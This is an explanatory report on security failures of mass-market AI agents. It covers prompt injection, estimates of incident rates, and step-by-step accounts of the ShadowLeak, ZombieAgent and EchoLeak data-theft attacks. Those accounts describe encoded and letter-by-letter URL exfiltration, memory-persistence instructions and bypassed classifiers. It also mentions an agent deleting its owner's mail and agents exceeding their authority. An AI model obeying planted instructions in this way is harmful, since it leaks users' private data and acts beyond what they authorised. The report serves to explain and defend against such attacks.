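# Security and confidentiality failures of AI agents with millions of users

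## What these agents are and what it means for them to fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a mailbox. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all work this way in at least some modes. They answer mail, book travel, buy things and write software for the general public. To do that, they hold users' private data and read a great deal of text written by strangers, a combination that causes most of the security problems peculiar to agents.

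The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. That covers a chat assistant with a few connected services, a browsing agent on the open web, and a coding agent on a programmer's machine.

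### The loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a mailbox. A second piece of software, which engineers call the harness or the wrapper, does that on the model's behalf. The security engineer Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, breaks the exchange between the two into steps. Take a user who asks an agent to read her inbox and book the dental check-up that her dentist has written to her about:

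1. The harness sends the model her request, with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model produces a specially structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it is a search of the mailbox for messages from the dentist.
3. The harness recognises the structure, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. It need not tell the user that it has done so.
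4. The model runs again on the longer input and produces the next call. In this way the agent checks her calendar, creates an entry for Thursday at ten and sends the dentist an acceptance.
5. When the model's output is an ordinary message and contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user, and the loop ends.

The model acts only by writing. Rescorla concludes from this that a harmful action and a harmful answer are the same fault. In both cases the model has produced the wrong text, and the only difference is whether a person reads it or a tool executes it.

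It is also very easy to give an agent new abilities. Each tool comes with a description, so a developer can add a calendar by giving the model that tool's description, without retraining the model. A tool might look up the weather or run any command on the user's computer.

Many of the relevant tools are connectors, links that let an agent read or change a user's account on another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can reach more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A provider can let an agent read an account without letting it change anything. When a Dot does background research that nobody requested, OpenAI restricts it to read-only tools, which cannot send messages, alter content in an app or control the browser. With a read-only mail connector, the agent in the example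 could find the dentist's message but not answer it.

Agents also have memory. The harness saves notes from earlier work and adds them to the model's input when they seem relevant, so the user may not have to repeat that they prefer mornings. The harness reuses false notes in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information long after the original source is gone.

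Finally, providers usually run the agent's programs in a sandbox or container, an isolated environment that limits which files a program can access and which network addresses it can contact. Each Dot has its own cloud computer. Meta tells Muse users that every agent has its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, according to a Reuters article that The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d!*. This isolation protects the provider's systems from the agent's code and keeps each user's data and running programs out of other users' reach.

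Isolating an agent in a container does much less to protect the user's mailbox, because a connector is meant to reach outside the container. Even an agent in a perfectly sealed machine can still access the user's mail. Some agents do not stay in the provider's cloud. Rescorla gives the examples of ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that the model can control as if it were the user, and Claude Code, which reads and edits files on the user's own machine.

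### One stream of text

By the time the agent has found the dentist's message, the model's input contains the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions for how the model should behave), the descriptions of the tools, the user's request, perhaps some notes from memory, and the body of every email the search returned. If the agent then opens the dentist's website to check the opening hours, the text of that page is added too.

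All of this reaches the model as a single stream. Developers put markers between the parts, but Rescorla judges them insufficient because a model can still mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from its user. A conventional mail program does not have this problem because it displays messages without trying to carry out the plain-English requests in them. An agent has to understand the message to be useful, and the user may well want it to do what the dentist asks.

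Developers have tried to train models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research with this aim, called Instruction Hierarchy. Such training changes how likely a model is to obey untrusted instructions, but it cannot guarantee that the model never will. The same model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and good behaviour in tests does not rule out bad behaviour later. According to Rescorla, nobody yet knows how to defend robustly against confusion between the two kinds of instructions, and doing so may be infeasible with current model designs.

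### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally sort failures by the property that the system has lost.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Suppose the inbox also holds bank statements, and a stranger has sent an email with instructions for the agent buried in it. The agent reads this email while looking for the dentist's, collects the statements and sends them to the stranger. OpenAI warns its users about nearly the same case, in which someone asks an agent to deal with the overnight mail and it shares her bank statements with an attacker. Such a transfer is called exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data to a place an attacker can read. Confidentiality can also fail without an attacker, for example if the agent attaches a bank statement to its reply to the dentist, who is not entitled to see it.

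Integrity means that data and memories change, and actions take place, only as an authorised person intended. In the example, it fails if a forged message leads the agent to cancel the real appointment. Nothing has leaked, and the user finds out when she arrives. Integrity also covers the advice an agent gives. OpenAI describes a flat-hunter whose agent reads a listing with an injected instruction and recommends that flat regardless of her criteria. Such a failure can be hard to notice because a skewed recommendation looks like any other.

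Availability means that the service works when its users need it. The agent fails to provide it if the provider's servers are down on the morning the last appointment is taken, or if a flood of junk mail uses up the user's allowance before the agent gets to the dentist's message.

One event can break more than one security property. Rescorla cites a case with no attacker, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of its owner, a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. Deleting mail against the owner's wishes is a loss of integrity, and it is also a loss of availability if she needs the mail that afternoon.

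### Attacks, errors and misuse

That case raises the question of whether a security failure requires an attacker. Rescorla follows a common convention in which "safety" covers misbehaviour when nobody is malicious and "security" covers misbehaviour that somebody has provoked, though he grants that the line can blur. The Frontier Model Forum defines agent security more broadly, to include accidental harm to users as well as attacks. The three properties fit the broader definition better because they concern what happened to the data or the service, and a bank statement is exposed whether it reached the wrong person through an attack or by accident.

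Read strictly, the definition of integrity would turn every mistake into a security failure, because no user intends her agent to make mistakes. A sensible limit is to count only actions the user did not authorise. If the agent picks ten o'clock when eleven would have suited her better, it has done an authorised job badly, which is an ordinary error. Deleting her mail when she only asked the agent to read it is a security failure, because she never authorised the deletion. Some cases are borderline, and sometimes the facts needed to settle them are missing. When Meta employees complained that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs, Reuters could not establish whether the figures belonged to other people, which would be a loss of confidentiality, or were invented by the model, which would be an error.

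Misuse is different because the agent does what its user wants, which is to harm somebody else, for instance by breaking into a company's network. The user's data stays private and the service keeps running. The Frontier Model Forum treats misuse as a separate subject from agent security, but the two overlap when users attack the service itself.

People use "prompt injection" in at least three ways. OpenAI uses it only for attacks by a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. The Frontier Model Forum calls that the indirect form and adds a direct one, in which the user types in malicious text to override the system's instructions. Rescorla mentions another usage, which classifies attacks by who supplied the data. An attack inside a document that the user uploads in good faith would then count as direct, even though the user is the victim. He considers direct and indirect injection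 conceptually the same.

It is useful to classify prompt injections by who wrote the instructions, because this shows who is attacking whom. In direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the instructions that govern the system. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The injection is indirect whether the agent fetched the content or the user pasted it in.

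A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its provider's rules, such as by presenting a forbidden request as part of a novel. Many direct injections are also jailbreaks, but not those that override only the instructions of a business other than the provider. For example, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's refund policy has overridden its system prompt without asking for anything the model's provider forbids.

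### Vulnerability, demonstration and incident

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A demonstration is a deliberate exploit under controlled conditions, typically by a researcher who uses test accounts to show that the weakness is real. An incident is an event in which confidentiality, integrity or availability actually failed. For example, a researcher who emails malicious instructions to her own test inbox and gets the agent to forward a fake bank statement has demonstrated a vulnerability. It would be an incident if a criminal used the same method to get a real user's bank statement.

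News coverage often confuses weaknesses found in testing with incidents that affected users. Rescorla lists researchers' demonstrations of indirect prompt injection against Google Workspace, Perplexity's Comet browser and ChatGPT Atlas, but these alone do not show that any member of the public lost data. Similarly, Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports that OpenAI's testing of Dots found some moderately severe cases of agents exceeding their authority, but no severe breaches or exfiltration. Those findings concern weaknesses in the product and affected no customers. The same article also mentions an actual incident, in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

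An attempt falls between a demonstration and an incident, because the attack is real but is not known to have worked. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific preprints with hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. This was indirect prompt injection in the wild, since the people who planted the instructions were not running an experiment. But it is unclear whether the instructions ever changed a review, so this does not count as an incident. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant degree, but that it expected them to put considerable time and money into it.

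### The open world and its size

An agent operates in an open world when it encounters content, websites and users that its provider did not choose. A tool that answers staff questions from a fixed set of company manuals is close to the opposite, since somebody has vetted both the manuals and the staff. In the dental example, anyone who knows the user's email address can put text into her inbox, and so into the model's input. The provider chose neither those senders nor the dentist's website, and it knows little about the user, who may be a patient with toothache or a person probing the service for weaknesses.

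The number of such users is very large, although published figures measure it only indirectly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", and press reports of the event attribute the figure to ChatGPT. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch in September, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, but not everyone who downloads an app uses it. Meta has said that around a quarter of the people who set up a Muse account return to it each day. That is a high rate for an app, but calculating the number of daily users would also require the total number of accounts.

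Neither headline number counts agent tasks. The closest substitute is a count of people. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that more than 35 million people a week use Codex and ChatGPT Work, the OpenAI products built for longer jobs, up from about 5 million for Codex alone in June. That is roughly 3% of the 1.2 billion. The figure probably understates how many people use agents, because ordinary ChatGPT can also browse the web and connect to other apps. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, but a query may be a single question that involves no tools. An agent that works through the night on one request may also add only one query to the count, however many emails and web pages it reads.

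## Why scale and the open web raise the risk

The case for expecting real incidents from agents with millions of users, and not only vulnerabilities, rests on three premises:

1. A useful agent must read what strangers write.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a current model will tell instructions from data.
3. At a large enough volume, any success rate above zero produces incidents.

If all three premises hold, even a provider with good defences should expect some of its users to be harmed. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the expected number of incidents depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

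### Keeping strangers' text out

The simplest way to keep an agent off the open web is to let it visit only approved sites. Some evidence suggests this would help. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. It found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, with a concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

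But approving a site does not vet everything on it. About 19% of the injections in their web crawl were in text posted by someone other than the site's operator, such as job adverts, marketplace listings and forum comments. Job boards and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top of the popularity ranking. Approving a large marketplace therefore also approves whatever its sellers post. It may also let in injections from advertisers. *Notes from Underground*, a 2026 study of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, describes plans to hide injections in adverts that load with a web page. OpenAI has a safeguard for the links its agents open, but says it is meant only to prevent data from leaking through the web address itself. It does not guarantee that the page is trustworthy.

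Approved lists work even less well for email. An agent that reads messages only from known senders will miss one from a new dentist, and an attacker can take over a known sender's account. Attackers can also reach an agent through the calendar. Proofpoint shows an invitation with hidden instructions that appeared in the recipient's calendar before he had accepted it.

So a list can make the first premise false for a narrow agent, such as one that only reads a company's manuals, but not for a general-purpose agent, because people use it to handle messages and pages that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the places where its browser agent may meet untrusted instructions "an effectively unbounded surface area".

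### Telling instructions from data

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains the second premise by contrast with an older attack, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command.

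Unlike a SQL database, a language model has no second channel to keep data separate from instructions. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that an NCSC author, named by The Record as David C., concluded from this that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

One reply is that better training could make the problem negligible in practice. OpenAI has tried this with the browser agent in Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection, tries it in a simulation of the agent, and uses a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection before trying again. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

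In a demonstration of one of these attacks, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the test inbox caused it to send the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had given every Atlas user a model retrained against attacks that the automated attacker had found.

This kind of training probably makes agents much harder to attack. But the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, so the earlier tests had missed real weaknesses, and the new tests may be missing others. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams against people, is unlikely to be fully "solved". The Decoder objects to the comparison because people can learn to recognise fraud, whereas only OpenAI can repair its model. That is a fair complaint about who is responsible, but it gives no reason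 to think that a complete repair is possible.

A model can recognise an attack and still comply with it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which models summarised web pages containing injections. In six trials, the model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway. In one of these, it warned about the page while producing the output the instruction specified.

Developers can also accept that models get confused and change the software around them. One model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted page and passes a few values in a fixed format, such as a date and a time, to a second model. The second model has the tools but receives only those values. A stranger can still supply a false date, but cannot tell the second model to send him the user's bank statements.

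The second premise still holds under such a design, but the design limits the damage that follows from it. It also makes the agent less flexible. If the user wants her agent to do whatever the dentist's message asks, the message has to influence what the agent does, and a form with boxes for date and time will not cover a request to bring an old X-ray. David C. mentioned one proposed fix whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the impact, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

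### Multiplying a small rate by a large number

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic:

compromised tasks = tasks × share that meet hostile content × share of those attacks that succeed

A hypothetical service handles 100 million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 exposes its agent to hostile content. That makes 1,000 attacks a day. If 1% of them succeed, 10 tasks are compromised each day, or 3,650 a year.

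This risk is small for an individual user. Someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of a compromise in a year. But if attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, the provider will have a day with no compromised tasks only about once in 60 years.

| Assumptions | Tasks a day | Tasks that meet hostile content | Attacks that succeed | Compromised a day | Compromised a year |
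|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 3,650 |
| Ten times the tasks | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 36,500 |
| Less hostile content | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 | 365 |
| More hostile content | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 36,500 |
| More resistant model | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 365 |
| Less resistant model | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 36,500 |
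| All three ten times lower | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 0.01 | about 4 |
| All three ten times higher | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 3.65 million |

A tenfold change in any one number changes the total tenfold, so a provider that makes its model ten times more resistant while its traffic grows tenfold will have as many incidents as before. Changing all three numbers together moves the estimate from about four incidents a year to several million. The premise therefore holds, but only in a weak form. A provider can expect incidents, but it cannot tell from this estimate how many there will be or how severe, since a "compromised task" may be a biased hotel recommendation or an emptied bank account.

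The assumed success rate is not unreasonable. The commercial models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%, although they were only summarising pages and had no tools. The share of tasks in which an agent encounters hostile content is much harder to estimate.

### How much hostile content there is

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, then Google's Gemini model classified the apparent intent of each passage, and finally people reviewed the results. The last two stages were necessary because most of the pages that matched were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt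 injection.

Most of the remaining injections were unimpressive. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, while others asked it to add context to a summary or promoted a business's own products. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page of endless text. A few injections were designed to steal data, and others would have deleted the files on a user's machine. Google judged that individual website authors had written most of the malicious ones as experiments or pranks. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

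The result that attracted most attention was a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google found by repeating the scan on several versions of the archive. If that rate continued for a year, the category would roughly triple. But Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could represent a few dozen pages or many thousands. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) also points out that three months of data are too few to form a historical series.

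Khodayari and colleagues supply the counts that Google left out, but only for one month. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 known phrases and variants, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is close to the assumed rate of one task in 100,000.

The closeness is partly a coincidence, because one task can involve many pages. An agent that reads 20 random pages per task would meet an injection about once in 6,200 tasks. But agents do not choose pages at random, and the injections were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (website addresses). Most agents would never visit one of those hosts, while an agent working through one might meet hundreds of injections.

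Most of these injections do not threaten the user. Site operators wrote about 80% of those in the crawl. Many were trying to stop AI companies from copying their pages, or to catch automated visitors by asking them to include a particular word in a reply. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these, on ten pages, were meant to extract data, and most of the 13 targeted the model's system prompt, not a user's secrets.

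If the calculation counts only attempts to extract data, the estimate falls from 3,650 a year to about three successful thefts. At most ten pages in 1.2 billion, or one in 120 million, contained such attempts. The estimate assumes that each of the 100 million daily tasks reads one random page and that 1% of attacks succeed.

Three is probably too low. Both studies searched for familiar phrases and would miss an attack worded unusually. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation swindlers use on people, more than simple commands to override instructions. The scans are therefore likely to miss the attacks that work best. They also exclude most social media, and a hostile website can show its injection to AI agents while sending the archive's crawler a harmless page. Most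 importantly, public archives don't contain private mailboxes, and an attacker can email an injection directly to chosen victims instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page.

### What attacks cost and who is paying

Criminals only attempt attacks they think are worthwhile, which is a more practical objection to the third premise than any doubt about the multiplication. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have been slow to target AI systems because attackers who can already steal passwords by deceiving people have little reason to learn a less reliable method. Google similarly notes that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action.

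Both companies expect the balance to change. Agents are becoming more valuable targets as they gain abilities, and Google says that attackers have begun to automate their work with agents, which lowers their costs. Proofpoint found tools on underground forums, priced from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, and in one sample the seller had put the instruction in a part of the PDF file that an agent might not process. The adverts show that criminals see a market for these tools, but not that anyone has used them to steal.

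Injection attempts on the open web have also become more overtly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudulent advert for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-checking system.

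The security company Forcepoint found hidden instructions for a complete PayPal payment and others that directed money to a donation link, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Google attributed most of what it found to individuals experimenting, while Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and inferred that somebody was producing them with shared tools. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

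In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such text does not by itself show that any user lost money. Proofpoint, Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against these attacks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Their examples are useful evidence that attackers are trying, but they do not establish how common the attempts are.

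### One model for everyone

The worked example treats attacks as independent, which is unrealistic when one model serves millions of people. Text that exploits a weakness in the model may work against a large share of the users who encounter it. Engineers call this correlated failure, because copies of the model tend to fail together. Unit 42 likewise says that a single hostile web page can influence AI systems for many users.

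If the model facing the same 1,000 exposed tasks a day resists every attack on 99 days out of 100 and none on the hundredth, the average is still 10 compromised tasks a day. But the provider sees three months of apparent safety and then 1,000 incidents in one day. It can therefore infer little about how bad the worst day could be from a low average attack success rate or a long quiet period.

Attackers can make that day worse because they choose how widely to spread an attack. Forcepoint found the same injection on many sites. It seemed to be a test, possibly to learn which AI systems were vulnerable before a more damaging attack. If an attacker found text that works half the time and emailed it to a million people whose agents read their mail, he would compromise 500,000 tasks, as many as the starting case produces in 137 years. A provider that had multiplied average exposure by average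 success rate would have badly underestimated the number of compromised tasks.

Several things keep copies of a model from all failing together. The same text may work once and fail the next time. Users connect different accounts and grant different permissions, and an email containing injected instructions has no effect until a user's request leads the agent to open it. For most attacks, it is probably pessimistic to assume that half of a million copies would fail.

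Sharing one model also has a large advantage, because the provider can repair it for everyone. With traditional software, millions of people may have to install an update, and some never do, whereas OpenAI could send its retrained Atlas model to all users as soon as it was ready. If an attack compromises 1,000 tasks a day, stopping it after one day instead of thirty prevents 29,000 incidents. Many attacks are also near-copies of one another, so training a model against a few patterns could defeat many of them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected.

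This kind of repair is the strongest answer to the third premise, and it could greatly reduce the total. When OpenAI finds an attack before criminals do, as it did with the resignation letter, the repair can arrive before there are any victims. Otherwise the provider has to notice that something is wrong, and the attack keeps working until the new model is ready. Every later model must also keep the repair, because hostile text can remain on the web after the model it was written for has been replaced. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

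## Data theft through instructions hidden in content

Instructions hidden in content such as a stranger's email can make an AI agent send its user's private data to an attacker. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication. An agent without private data or a way to send it out might still obey the instructions, but it would not leak the data.

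Suppose a user's inbox holds both bank statements and a malicious email. If she gives her agent access only to a separate mailbox for appointments, it may still follow a stranger's instructions to search for bank statements, but it will find none. If she keeps the statements in a folder that only she can add to, and the agent can read nothing else, no stranger can give it instructions. If the agent can read the whole inbox but cannot send mail, open web addresses or display links and images, it may include the statements in its answer, but only she will see them. Blocking these channels protects only confidentiality, since an agent that can delete mail could still delete hers on a stranger's instructions.

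The conditions are hard to keep separate in practice because one tool often supplies several of them. A mailbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so a connector that also lets the agent send mail completes the trifecta. Web browsing exposes the agent to untrusted pages and gives it a way to send data out, so a user who connects a read-only mailbox and turns on browsing also creates all three conditions.

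Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has this combination. "Easily" now seems too strong for crude attacks, since the commercial models that Khodayari and colleagues tested almost always ignored them. The trifecta is useful for identifying where theft is possible, but of little use for estimating how likely it is.

### From the planted text to the attacker's server

The attacker first places text where the agent will read it, most obviously in an email, but also in a shared document or calendar invitation. The Hacker News describes a flaw called GeminiJack, in which attackers could hide instructions to Google's Gemini Enterprise in any of the three and obtain corporate data. The text can be white on a white background or sit at the bottom of a long thread. The agent reads the underlying text however it looks on the screen.

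The hidden instructions have no effect until the agent retrieves them. Researchers call many of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything in it. She usually has to use the agent, though, for instance by asking for a summary of the day's mail. Some assistants search the mailbox for passages relevant to each question and add them to the model's input, so an attacker has a reason to write about subjects the victim is likely to ask about.

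For the attack to work, the model must then treat the stranger's text as part of its task and follow it. Next, it collects the data using the access the user gave it. This step looks like ordinary work, because the agent is meant to do things like search a mailbox for a name or a bank statement.

The last step is to get the data out, and most attacks do this with a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends its address to the website, which commonly logs it. If the agent requests an address on the attacker's server with an account number added to the end, the attacker can read the number in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

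An agent can make such a request in several ways. A link in its answer leaks the data only if the user clicks it. An image needs no click, because the chat window fetches it automatically to display it. The security company PromptArmor points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram can also make a link leak data without a click, when they request the page to build a preview. An agent with a browsing tool can open the address itself.

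If the provider allows requests only to approved sites, the attacker can look for an approved service that will fetch any address it receives. Some leaks do not involve a link in the chat. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a leak through the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. Once the victim had sent ChatGPT a malicious prompt, every later message in that chat could leak.

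Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. This is sensible, since engineers can block a specific route. But the model may still follow instructions in strangers' emails, and the next researcher only has to find another route.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025 followed this pattern. The first used Deep Research, a mode that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time.

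Radware's *ShadowLeak*, an account by the security company that found the flaw, describes a test mailbox containing a genuine-looking personnel email with an employee's name and address. It also held an email from the "attacker" that appeared to be about a company restructuring but contained instructions to the agent. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail about a new employee, the agent read both emails. It then opened a web address on the attacker's server with the employee's details attached, without asking the user or showing anything.

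A plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address failed, and so did one claiming that the user had asked for it. The researchers found it fairly easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but hard to make it open a suspicious address, which it tended to look up in a search engine instead. They asked the agent which browsing tool it had, and read the visible parts of its reasoning to see where each attempt had failed.

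When the email told the agent to use that tool and keep retrying, some requests got through, but often without the data. The final version of the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The software that handled the web request then received a string that looked meaningless and did not recognise it as personal information.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of this version. The researchers tested a finished attack on one product, in a mailbox they had prepared, so the figure does not measure how often malicious emails succeed in general. It is still worrying, because an equally patient criminal would also discard the failed versions and send only the one that worked.

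Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes researchers' findings to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

ShadowLeak depended on the agent writing a new web address containing the stolen data. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded by prohibiting ChatGPT from altering addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as received, but it would not add anything to it, even when explicitly instructed to.

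On 26 September Radware reported an attack that worked within this rule. The malicious email listed a complete address for each letter and digit, and told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the data. ChatGPT did not alter any address, and the attacker could read the data from the sequence of requests in the server's log. To preserve the order, Radware provided a separate set of addresses for each position in the text.

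The restriction had slowed the leak without stopping it. With ten addresses for each digit's position, an agent can leak a six-digit login code in six requests. Choosing one address from a list of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits of information, so a list of 36 conveys about 5 bits per request and a list of 1,024 conveys 10. An attacker who can observe any choice that depends on private data can learn some of that data. Inspecting each address separately will not reveal the leak, because every address on the list is harmless by itself.

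In 2023, the security blog Embrace The Red had already described the use of a separate address for each letter, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI's restriction therefore did not block a method that had been public for about two years.

ZombieAgent could also outlast the conversation in which it began. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using a connector, and from opening an attacker's addresses from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. ChatGPT would also follow instructions to change its memories if they were in a file that the user had shared.

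In Radware's demonstration, the user shared one malicious file, and ChatGPT saved two instructions to memory. The first was to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. The rule about addresses in memory did not apply because the addresses stayed in the email, which ChatGPT read through the Gmail connector. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the theft before answering each question, even in a new chat.

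OpenAI's two rules were in effect an attempt to keep parts of the trifecta apart. They failed because memory carried an instruction from one chat into others, where ChatGPT had private data and a way to send it. If an agent remembers things between conversations, checking that each conversation is safe by itself is therefore not enough.

A further variant could spread from user to user because the agent sent addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, whose server mailed the same malicious message to each one. Radware demonstrated the technique but did not report any spread among real users. Bugcrowd reproduced the theft on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

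In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter test for web addresses. The agent may load an address automatically only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already seen that exact address. Otherwise it must try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI had rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link could begin at a trusted site and end at the attacker's.

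This is a much better defence against ShadowLeak, because an address containing a particular user's account number is unlikely to have appeared on the public web. It also makes the letter-by-letter method harder, since the crawler must already have recorded every address on the attacker's list. But Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a large website or blog probably has 36 suitable pages in the index. It suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would restrict the leak further.

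The check also has to be built into every product. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but according to Embrace The Red, it was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI has since said that its current mechanism covers navigation in its Atlas browser, as well as searches and navigation in Deep Research. When the mechanism detects that the agent would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

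### Why the user's company sees nothing

Companies normally look for data theft on their own networks and machines. A web gateway inspects traffic between staff and the internet, and monitoring software runs on each laptop. When an attack uses an image in the agent's answer, the employee's browser requests the image, so these tools can inspect that request.

In the ShadowLeak attack, the stolen data never crossed the customer's network. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent ran in OpenAI's cloud, read an employee's mail through the Gmail connector and opened the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers. The company could have observed only that the employee asked ChatGPT for a report and received one. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that the researchers called such threats "nearly impossible to detect" for a business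 customer.

OpenAI may be able to detect the theft, because it operates the browsing tool and can log the addresses that the tool opens. Google could log that ChatGPT had read certain emails, but this would look normal because the user authorised ChatGPT to read her mail. The provider whose product leaked the data therefore probably has the best evidence of a theft.

### The same weakness in other products

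Researchers have found similar flaws in Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it got past four defences:

1. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections. The email evaded it by reading like an ordinary request to a human colleague.
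2. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it recognised only one of the two common ways of writing them.
3. A link would still have needed a click. The attack used an image instead, which the chat window fetched automatically.
4. The window could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's.

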